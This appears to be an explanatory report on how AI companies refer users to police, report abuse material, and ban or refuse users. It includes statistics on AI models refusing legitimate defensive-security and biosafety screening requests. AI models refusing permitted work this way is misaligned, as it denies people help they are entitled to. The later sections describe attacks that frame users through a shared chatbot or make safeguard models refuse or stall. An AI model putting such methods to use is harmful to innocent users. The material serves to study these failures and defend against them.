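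A privilege would protect both consumers and companies. It could stop a former employer from demanding Ana's chats in a lawsuit, but it would also help OpenAI, which has spent more than a year resisting demands for its logs. A broad version might have kept the Tumbler Ridge conversations from the victims' families. Lawmakers could let users, or their families if they die, waive the privilege, and could bar AI companies from using it to hide their own products' replies. Those rules still wouldn't cover a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the user was the attacker, so the law would also need an exception for people the user had harmed.

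## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's reviewers examined the attacker's ChatGPT account and decided against a referral, which is a report about a user that a company makes to the police on its own initiative. Making more referrals may give police a chance to stop a killing, but making too many will send them to the homes of harmless people.

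### The decision before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025. According to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), human reviewers then found that the user had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. The reviewers did not refer the case to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

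The user opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned people who come back missed it. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI found the second account only after the police released her name. In April Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

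The ban may even have made her harder to spot, because reviewers who look at a new account see no history of violent chats, so the same message looks less alarming. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a Mother Jones investigation alleging that in the months before the attack, ChatGPT advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies. Some of those conversations may have been on the second account.

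Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police might have visited her in the summer of 2025, found no crime and left. After an attack, people can also easily overestimate how clear the warning was. The Canadian Press reported that Judge Corley's order of 3 December makes most of the chats public, so outsiders should soon be able to judge this better.

### What OpenAI changed

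OpenAI used to require signs of credible and imminent planning before it reported a user to the police. It still looks for a credible and imminent risk to other people, but the user doesn't have to mention a target, a weapon or a time. Suppose a teenager writes for weeks about wanting to hurt classmates and asks how long the police take to arrive, but never names a school or a date. Under the old threshold, reviewers might only have banned the teenager, whereas now they can call the police. The new threshold also leaves more to reviewers' judgement, and OpenAI asks mental health and behavioural experts for help with difficult cases.

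O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The letter describes changes that OpenAI had made over the previous several months, although Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presents the looser threshold as a new promise. The company had probably begun to relax its criteria before the shooting, so it could have used the new criteria to recheck people it had recently banned for violence. The letter mentions no such check.

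Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals from July to September. OpenAI has over a billion weekly users, so that is about one referral for every five million of them. The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the new threshold's effect on the number of referrals is unknown. It also didn't say how many of the people it referred were arrested or turned out to be harmless.

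Less is known about when Anthropic reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which the company voluntarily reported a conversation. One involved an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral.

### Does the law require a referral?

In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report a threat. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article about one referral, points out that the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give user data to the authorities in an emergency but sets no rule for when it should. It isn't settled whether the Act covers chatbots.

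The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude, so the duty may not cover an ordinary private chat.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, 2026), and in October it was still only proposed legislation. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and would put in place crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (paNOW, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). It is unclear whether a protocol for violence would have to include calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's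 effects on constitutional rights, lists protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

A court could create a duty sooner. In September, British Columbia announced a lawsuit in California against OpenAI for failing to notify the police. The Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026) adds that the province's attorney general had sent the federal government ideas for changing the Criminal Code.

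If the province wins, companies will have a strong reason to report more people. The families of eight victims can sue a company for not reporting a user, but a man who spent an unpleasant hour with two police officers because a company reported him will rarely find it worth suing. Copyright law gives platforms a similar reason to remove a video before checking the complaint.

### A father's photographs for the doctor

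The opposite error became famous in August 2022, when Kashmir Hill wrote in The New York Times about a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed the account and reported him.

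The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything Google held about Mark, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He could not reach Mark by phone or email because Google had provided both and shut them down.

Even after the police cleared him, Google refused to give the account back. He had lost years of email, his contacts, his phone number and the photographs of his son's early life. Without the number and the email address, he also couldn't receive the codes he needed to log in to other services. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had gone through nearly the same thing.

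The police corrected their part of the error because they could ask what the pictures were for. Google's human review hadn't prevented the report, and the company stood by its decision. Google might have spared both men much of the harm by reopening their accounts once the police closed their cases.

### Why child abuse reports are different

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which OpenAI says reviews them and sends them to law enforcement. A report can include the image and information about both the user and the child.

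These reports are far more common than referrals over violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of them for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the number of referrals over violence if those were made at the following quarter's rate. The number of people reported is probably lower, since OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or picture. The reports are more common partly because the law requires them, and partly because possessing such a picture is usually a crime in itself, while a violent message only helps to predict one.

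Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the same six months. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* divides them by how the company found the material.

| How Anthropic found the material | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1% |
| Not explained | 254 | 2% |

Software that checks pictures against a list of fingerprints of known images doesn't have to judge what a picture shows, because people have already judged every image on the list. It can still be wrong if the list contains a mistake or if two different pictures have similar fingerprints.

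A classifier evaluates pictures that people may never have reviewed by comparing them with patterns it learned in training. A medical photograph can share most of those patterns with an abusive one. The two differ in why someone took them, which often isn't visible in the picture. Mark's photographs were new, so they couldn't have been on a list of known images. But a company that relied only on such a list would miss new pictures, including those of children who are still being abused.

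If 1% of Anthropic's classifier reports were mistaken, about 20 would concern innocent pictures. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of its reports turned out to be wrong, so the real rate could be higher or lower. More services may soon use similar classifiers. OpenAI released a detection tool in November (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*), and if many companies adopt it, an innocent family could lose several accounts over one photograph.

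Neither method can identify who uploaded a picture. Even when a match with a known image is nearly certain, the account's owner may be innocent if somebody else was using the account.

### What happens after a referral

In March 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man began confiding in ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May. An officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report.

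The police went to check on the woman. She told them he had kept contacting her from new numbers after she tried to block him, and she had saved screenshots of his messages. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation. The referral seems to have been justified, since the woman's own evidence supported it.

The evidence in the Brazilian case is harder to judge. A 36-year-old farmer had discussed killing his eight-year-old son in messages to ChatGPT over nearly two months. OpenAI again went to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. The police believed he meant to act by 20 June and arrested him on 19 June. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a BBC report, *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче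 вбити сина* (2026). An officer said everything OpenAI had reported proved true.

The farmer denies that he intended to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so the release doesn't show that the police thought he was harmless. By late September nobody had charged him, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. The rope could point to suicide rather than murder. The referral may have saved a child, or it may have led the police to detain a despairing man who was no danger to his son because of what he typed.

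In both cases the police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The farmer's lawyer has reasonably objected to this. A message such as "then I'd wait for her outside" looks less threatening if the chatbot had just asked how the next chapter of a novel begins. The replies could also count against the user, for example by showing that he ignored repeated advice to get help.

### Could somebody frame a user this way?

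Suppose Ana's former manager guesses the password to her ChatGPT account. Over a week he types messages about shooting her colleagues, and he deletes each chat so that she won't notice. OpenAI's software flags the messages, a reviewer finds them credible, and the company reports them to the police, who come to Ana's door because the threats were sent from her account.

None of the referrals described publicly in any detail is known to have involved framing. The man in Florida pleaded guilty, and the farmer's defence is that he didn't mean what he wrote. But this is weak evidence that framing doesn't happen, because OpenAI has published almost nothing about the more than 200 referrals it made in a single quarter. Attackers may also have an easier method that requires no password. Some already make hoax emergency calls to send armed police to an enemy's home, a tactic known as swatting.

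Still, a false referral could be more convincing than a hoax call, because it comes from a large company whose staff have reviewed the messages, and it includes a written record. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at a user's behaviour over time. This would help if violent messages suddenly appeared in an account otherwise used for recipes, but the document doesn't mention any check on who typed them.

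Login records could expose a stranger who logged in from an unfamiliar device in another city. They would be much less useful against an abusive husband who used his wife's laptop at home, because his messages would come from her usual device and internet address. The police would need evidence from outside the account, such as proof that she was at work when somebody typed the threats.

A victim can also incriminate herself by accident. If the manager sends Ana threats and she pastes them into ChatGPT to ask whether she should go to the police, her account will contain detailed threats of violence. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation will understand that she received the threats, but an officer who receives only her messages may take longer to realize this.

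### How sure should a company be?

The case for a low threshold is that a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary visit from the police. Let p be the probability that a flagged user will attack someone unless stopped. Let B be the harm that a referral would prevent on average if the user is dangerous, and C the harm it would do if the user isn't. A referral does more good than harm if

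p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). If B is 99 times as large as C, the company should call the police about anyone with more than a 1% chance of attacking. It also knows less than the police, who may have other complaints about the same person or know that he owns guns. A weak warning from a chatbot may be the piece they were missing.

This reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on what the police do. If they would stop only one attack in ten, B is a tenth as large, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. The threshold also rises to about 9% if they respond with an armed raid that does ten times as much harm to an innocent person as a conversation on the doorstep.

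If a company reported every user it judged at least 1% likely to carry out an attack, up to 99 of every 100 people just above that threshold would be harmless. If one user in 10,000 were just above it, a service with a billion users would refer 100,000 people. The police would then have their own backlog, which could delay their response to a real attacker.

The strongest reason for a high threshold is that people may otherwise stop confiding in AI. The Chinese article on the Florida case raises this concern and compares it to a debate about therapists. California's highest court ruled in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Critics warned that violent patients would avoid therapy or hide their thoughts.

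Some evidence supports the critics. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced such duties at different times, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. A rule meant to prevent killings could therefore cause some. But this is one study, and it didn't observe what patients told their therapists. People may also treat a chatbot differently from a therapist.

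OpenAI tries to limit this effect by treating self-harm separately. If users say they want to hurt themselves, ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines and other help, and the company doesn't refer them to the police. But danger to oneself and danger to others often occur together. The man in Florida wrote about killing his former girlfriend and then himself, and the farmer also talked about suicide. Someone who is suicidal and furious at an ex-partner may reasonably wonder which rule will apply to her.

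A therapist knows the patient, can ask another question and is trained to judge the answer. An AI company has text from a person it has never met, who may be writing fiction. This supports a higher threshold for reporting than a therapist's, though not one as rigid as OpenAI's old rule seems to have been in practice. A person can be dangerous without typing out a date and a target, and many attackers would have little reason to do so. OpenAI's new threshold is better if experienced people apply it and check how their decisions turn out.

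### Safeguards that help both sides

Much of the disagreement disappears if a company has more options than banning the user or calling the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes several that OpenAI announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who is fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. The company already tells parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence. A parent may know whether a child is writing a horror story or has access to a gun. But telling parents could be dangerous if the child is angry at them or afraid of them.

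Milder steps also have a drawback, because a person whose chats keep ending can move to another service that has no record of the earlier warnings. A company that bans someone for violent plans should therefore keep looking for new accounts by that person and review the case if one appears. It should also review recent bans whenever it lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police.

When a company calls the police, it should send the AI's relevant replies along with the user's messages, and say what it doesn't know, including whether the account's owner wrote the messages. The police can then treat the referral as a lead to check. In Florida, they spoke to the woman before arresting anyone, which protected her and tested the accusation. In the case behind the *Tarasoff* ruling, the therapist had alerted the campus police, who briefly held the patient and let him go, but nobody warned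 the woman he later killed.

Getting a report to the police quickly helps innocent people as well as victims, because it gives officers time to ask questions before they make an arrest. The Brazilian state police received the farmer's case only three days before they arrested him, after it had passed through the FBI and a ministry in Brasília. OpenAI has promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, and other countries could ask for the same.

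A company can learn whether its threshold is right only by following up on its decisions. It could ask the police what happened after each referral, and have independent experts review a random sample of the cases its staff decided not to refer. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't promised referral figures by country. The most useful numbers would be how many people the police found to be dangerous, how many they cleared, and how many of the cleared users got their accounts back.

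## Can misuse classifiers be made to punish innocent users?

Most people whom an AI company wrongly flags get a refusal, a warning or a closed account, and never hear from the police. They then have to persuade the company that its software made a mistake. Misuse classifiers make many mistakes on their own, and attackers can try to cause more.

### What do Anthropic's ban figures show?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. It reported far fewer bans and reversals for the second half of 2025.

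| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Neither the 0.37% nor the 10.6% is the share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong, because more than 96% of banned users never appealed. The first figure makes the system look very accurate, and the second makes it look much worse. Some of the users who didn't appeal knew they had broken a rule. Many of the accounts may belong to people who create them in bulk with software and find it easier to open another than to appeal. Innocent users may also give up, or may have stopped using Claude and never learn of the ban.

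If all 11.4 million bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have made 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably far too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But if software ran 90% of the banned accounts and nobody appealed those bans, real people would have held the other 1.14 million accounts, and about a third of them would have appealed. On the same data, Anthropic would then have reversed 3.7% of the bans on real people, ten times the 0.37% reversal rate for all bans.

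Even the number of reversed bans is only a rough count of mistakes, because Anthropic may have reinstated some guilty users and rejected appeals from some innocent ones. It also bans people for breaching its terms of service or for opening an account in a country it doesn't serve, and its figures don't separate these reasons. So we can't use the figures to calculate the precision of its misuse classifiers, which is the share of flagged accounts that really were misusing Claude.

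The change between the two periods is equally hard to interpret. Banned users appealed about as often as before, but they won three times as often. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more careful. It may also have started banning more people for reasons that are easy to clear up, such as a wrong guess about where they live. In the EU, Facebook restored 23% of the closed accounts whose owners complained in the first half of 2025, but the two companies ban people for such different things that the comparison doesn't show Anthropic is more accurate.

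### What a wrongful ban is like

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, relays her story from The New York Times, along with that of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years.

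After hackers took over Rodney's accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted the material, the detector may have flagged it correctly, but Meta punished the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes another user, whose case Meta's AI closed without letting her appeal.

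More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, but the company is relying less on human reviewers. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and that the company wanted to automate at least 90% of some categories by the end of the year. Some employees have warned that Meta is making this change too fast and with too little oversight. The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, though Meta says its reason is quality.

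Meta says its new models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts The New York Times asked about. The new models may be better, but the error figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many people Meta wrongly bans. The total could still go up. If cheap software makes 30% more decisions than people did, with 13% fewer errors per decision, it makes about 13% more errors overall.

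Timing can make an error much more harmful. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against Donald Trump, in the middle of a national day of action. The page disappeared for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not regain access for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that the next day Meta gave a different explanation: a tool using Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, which resembled bot activity. Meta did not say who was running the tool.

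Whether opponents could get an account suspended on purpose depends on which explanation is right. A rule that suspended an account for other people's comments would be easy to exploit, because strangers can flood a page with comments. To make an account read too fast, an attacker would normally have to control it. Nothing in Meta's explanation suggests an attack.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his campaign's accounts and favouring his opponent in the October election. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Prosecutors told the electoral court that the errors had varied by candidate, which they thought undermined this explanation. Meta told the court it would have a human check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta can evidently provide quick human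 review under court scrutiny, although Hanson waited a week for her refusal.

Some groups say that Meta wrongly bans them more often than others. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. If the pattern is real, a detector might be misreading the words that queer people use about themselves, or hostile users might be reporting them more often. Queer and progressive users may also be better organised to complain than other people who lose accounts. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how often Meta wrongly bans comparable accounts of other kinds, which Meta's statements about its overall error rate don't show.

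### Whose harmless requests do AI models refuse?

Researchers can measure an AI model's false positives directly by sending it requests they know to be harmless. These tests usually count refusals rather than bans. A refusal does less damage than a ban, but on some services flagged requests also count towards a suspension.

People who defend computer networks routinely have to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that students had typed during an American competition in which they defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from an authorised defender, yet three AI models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided giving usable help as refusals.

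| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Closing weak points in a system | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from a few features like these words, and another to predict them from a numerical summary of each request's meaning. Given one refused and one answered request, the first program identified the refused one 57% of the time, barely better than chance, and the second 83% of the time. The models seem to have reacted to more than particular words, refusing requests that resembled attacks in meaning, as defensive requests often do.

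The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of requests without such an explanation. Students may have explained themselves mainly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also tested the same requests with the explanations removed, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. A model can't check whether someone is authorised, and attackers often claim to be. Ignoring the claim would therefore be reasonable, but treating it as a sign of guilt punishes people for being open.

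Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so the problem varied a lot between companies. All three models date from 2024, and today's may behave differently.

Newer models also refuse harmless work in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 stand-ins for biological sequences, half representing toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of the 100 harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Refusing the toxins was also a failure, because the task was to screen for danger. A laboratory using Sonnet 5 as a safety check would have got no answer for 94 of the 200 sequences.

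Companies can reduce such errors. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and cut the number of questions they blocked by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). If the figure is accurate, the old safeguards mostly blocked people who, by Anthropic's current standard, should have received an answer.

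After the change, Fable 5 still restricted virology, toxicology, professional biological research and drug development. A toxicologist with a legitimate question is therefore still restricted. Anthropic restricts her field deliberately because some of its knowledge could help somebody build a weapon, so a more accurate classifier would not help her unless Anthropic also changed the rule or found a way to recognise her as a legitimate user.

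False positives add up when a system uses several safeguards in a row. If four independent filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless questions, together they block 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴). *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, calculates the same rate for its own layers if each could block a question independently, and calls that unacceptable for a public service. It therefore lets most layers only raise a risk score. It assumes that about 30% of flags would then lead to a block, which should bring wrongful refusals below 3%. These figures are estimates from earlier research, not measurements of a working chatbot.

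A service often has to accept more false positives to catch more dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (2026) cites a study of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. It also cites work in which extra training reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe. A company that sees many false positives may therefore be able to reduce them to some extent without missing more dangerous requests.

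### How could an outsider get a whole company blocked?

An attacker may need only the chat window to frame a company that runs a public chatbot, whereas Ana's former manager needed her password to frame her by posting from her account.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps small businesses secure their websites, and the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. A competitor signs up as a customer and spends an evening asking it for malware. The company's software passes every question on to OpenAI, so the malware requests arrive under the company's name, among thousands of honest ones.

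OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the checks OpenAI may apply to models it rates as a high or critical cybersecurity risk. Software looks for suspicious activity, and if a customer company's requests exceed certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke its access. If the company hasn't labelled its individual users, everyone in the organisation can lose access. The block appears to last seven days, since OpenAI tells companies that need access back sooner to contact support. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

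For GPT-5, where the main concern is biology and chemistry, OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly crosses a threshold. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. An attacker would have to keep sending requests for a week, and the organisation would have a chance to find and remove them.

Anthropic also bases its warnings on violations across a business customer's entire account, and it can pause an organisation for unusual activity. Anyone whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review of the pause. Neither company publishes its exact thresholds in these rules, which makes it harder for an attacker to know how many forbidden requests to send but also prevents an honest customer from seeing how close it is to a block.

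Developers noticed the danger some time ago. In *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, an undated thread about o1 models on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked whether any malicious user could get an entire developer account suspended. Another said it had taken weeks to get an account back, and a third said OpenAI had rejected the prompt "hi". These people were describing what looked like errors, not attacks, and the thread doesn't show that anyone has deliberately gotten a developer's account suspended. But a company that lost access because of a saboteur might see the same error message and could easily assume that it had been flagged by mistake.

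Professional users face a milder version of this problem even when nobody is trying to get them flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of requests about network defence, a security team that sends 200 a day will get about four false flags a day, while someone who sends one a month will probably never get two. A threshold based on the number of flags is therefore most likely to penalise professionals, and one based on the share of requests flagged would be fairer to them.

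### What does a safety identifier change?

A safety identifier is a code that a company attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes but doesn't require them. If Ana's employer uses them, OpenAI can see that all the requests for malware came from one customer. Under its cybersecurity rules, after a human review and warnings, OpenAI may then revoke that customer's access while everyone else keeps using the chatbot.

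This protection is far from complete. The competitor can open twenty accounts and spread the requests among them, and OpenAI warns that an organisation can still lose its access after repeated violations. If the chatbot requires no login, OpenAI suggests sending a code for each session, but the attacker can get a new code by starting a new session. Ana's employer could make new accounts harder to open by asking for a credit card or identity document, as OpenAI suggests, though this would put off some honest customers.

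The narrower penalty can also punish the wrong customer. Suppose the competitor steals a baker's password for the chatbot and sends the requests from her account. Under the GPT-5 rules, OpenAI blocks an identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and it says it can't currently unblock one. Ana's employer could give the baker a new identifier after she proves what happened. But OpenAI also tells companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the employer might appear to be helping a violator. OpenAI should at least make such blocks reversible, because nobody can be certain who sent the requests.

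Identifiers also reduce users' privacy somewhat. Without them, OpenAI receives the baker's questions mixed with every other customer's. A stable identifier links months of her questions into a single record, which may show that her shop has no backups, that she fired an employee who knew the passwords, and that somebody has been threatening her. If a classifier flags some of her questions, the provider may also keep the text longer than usual.

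OpenAI tells companies to hash each user's name or email address, turning it into a scrambled code, before sending it. This keeps the address from OpenAI, but an ordinary hash always turns the same address into the same code, so anyone who obtains the codes can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Ana's employer can prevent this by using a keyed hash, such as the HMAC that Facebook uses to verify reported messages, and keeping the key secret, or by giving each customer a random code.

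The employer can still look up whose code it is, which it needs to do to warn or remove the competitor. An investigator could therefore ask OpenAI for the conversations and Ana's employer for the name. The employer could keep each record short by replacing everyone's codes every few months, but each change would give a blocked attacker a fresh start.

For a chatbot like this one, the identifiers are probably worth using, since a week without service would hurt thousands of customers and a well-made code reveals little by itself. A service for people hiding from violent partners might reasonably decide against them. It would then run a greater risk of losing access, so it would need to screen requests itself before passing them on. OpenAI offers companies a free moderation tool that could help, though it can make mistakes. One developer in the forum thread said the tool had found nothing wrong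 with a prompt that o1 then rejected.

### Can attackers make safeguards refuse or stall?

An attacker may be able to get innocent users blocked without sending anything forbidden. Research on attacks against AI safeguards has mostly asked how to get harmful requests past them, but the same weaknesses can be used to make them reject harmless ones. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025; first released in 2024) made Llama Guard 3, a safeguard model from Meta, reject more than 97% of harmless requests.

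To get that result, the attacker had to tamper with the victim's requests, which is much harder than typing into a public chatbot. The safeguard is also old, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to current systems. The paper's lasting contribution is to treat a false positive as something an attacker might want. A safeguard that rarely refuses harmless requests by accident could still refuse them nearly every time when someone is trying to trigger a refusal.

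Companies increasingly use AI agents, which read web pages or files and then take actions such as running a program. Some have a second model check each action before the agent may continue. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that malicious content can make these checks take far longer than they should. In tests on four kinds of agent system, the longest checks took from 18 to 148 times the normal time. At 148 times, a check that normally takes two seconds holds up the agent for almost five minutes.

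A single malicious document could also slow down other agents that relied on the same safeguard. This is similar to flooding a human review queue, except that the reviewer is a machine. The other agents' owners may not know that a safeguard is causing the delay.

The obvious defence is a time limit, but the system then needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. Attackers can use delay to get dangerous actions approved if the rule is to allow the action, or to stop harmless ones if the rule is to refuse it. Zhou and colleagues tried several defences, and none solved the problem. More capable safeguard models sometimes took even longer.

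Neither attack bans anybody by itself, but either could lead to punishment if a provider counted every rejected request as evidence against the account that sent it. An attacker who made a safeguard reject a hospital's ordinary questions could then also push the hospital towards a suspension. To avoid this, a provider can have a different system or a person check what the user asked before adding anything to the account's record.

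Other automated systems that protect accounts can also be attacked. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Companies are giving such software the power to restore or remove accounts because people can't handle the volume, and that power makes it worth attacking.

### Which remedies would help innocent users?

A small first penalty limits the damage from a mistake, whoever caused it. OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. If they find nothing wrong, the user gets the answer after a short delay. Anthropic's biology safeguards on Fable 5 downgrade a flagged question instead of closing the account, so a false positive slightly lowers the quality of the answer.

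Instagram has a large gap in its scale of penalties. The Oversight Board found that its only penalty for repeat violators short of a permanent ban is a restriction on live broadcasting, which many users never do. The Board suggests letting repeat violators read but not post for a while. McConnell, a Board member, says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that many of the large platforms, if not all, have similar problems.

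Gradual penalties give a real abuser more time. A company has good reason to immediately close the account of someone who shares images of child abuse or plans an attack. But these accusations also hurt innocent people most, so after closing such an account, the company should have a person review these cases soonest. It can keep the account closed during the review as long as it doesn't delete anything. Anthropic lets banned users log in to delete their accounts and export their data, though it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. Similar rules would have saved the family photographs that the San Francisco father lost because of Google's error.

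Explaining the decision helps a wrongly accused person only if the explanation is specific enough to rebut. The label "fraud and deception" gave Camille Hanson nothing to rebut. If Ana's employer learns the time of the suspicious requests, the rule they broke and the identifier that sent them, it can find the competitor's account within minutes. Companies worry that such details teach abusers how to avoid detection. This is a fair objection to publishing a classifier's thresholds or inner workings, but a much weaker one to telling people which rule they supposedly broke and when, because a real abuser already knows what they sent.

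The Oversight Board considers appeals ineffective if they run through the same automated process with the same inputs, and some people who wrote to it said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Appeals don't always need a human reviewer. Only about an hour after Meta suspended No Kings, an automated review found that it should not have done so. But software can't easily weigh a baker's evidence that somebody stole her password, or ask her a question nobody had anticipated.

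Anthropic seems large enough to afford human review of every appeal. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 66,000 hours, or 66 people working 1,000 hours each over the half-year. Checking all 11.4 million bans in the same way would take 1,900 people. The company could save time on appeals by letting software decide the clearest ones in the user's favour. Anthropic says on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal after a recent launch.

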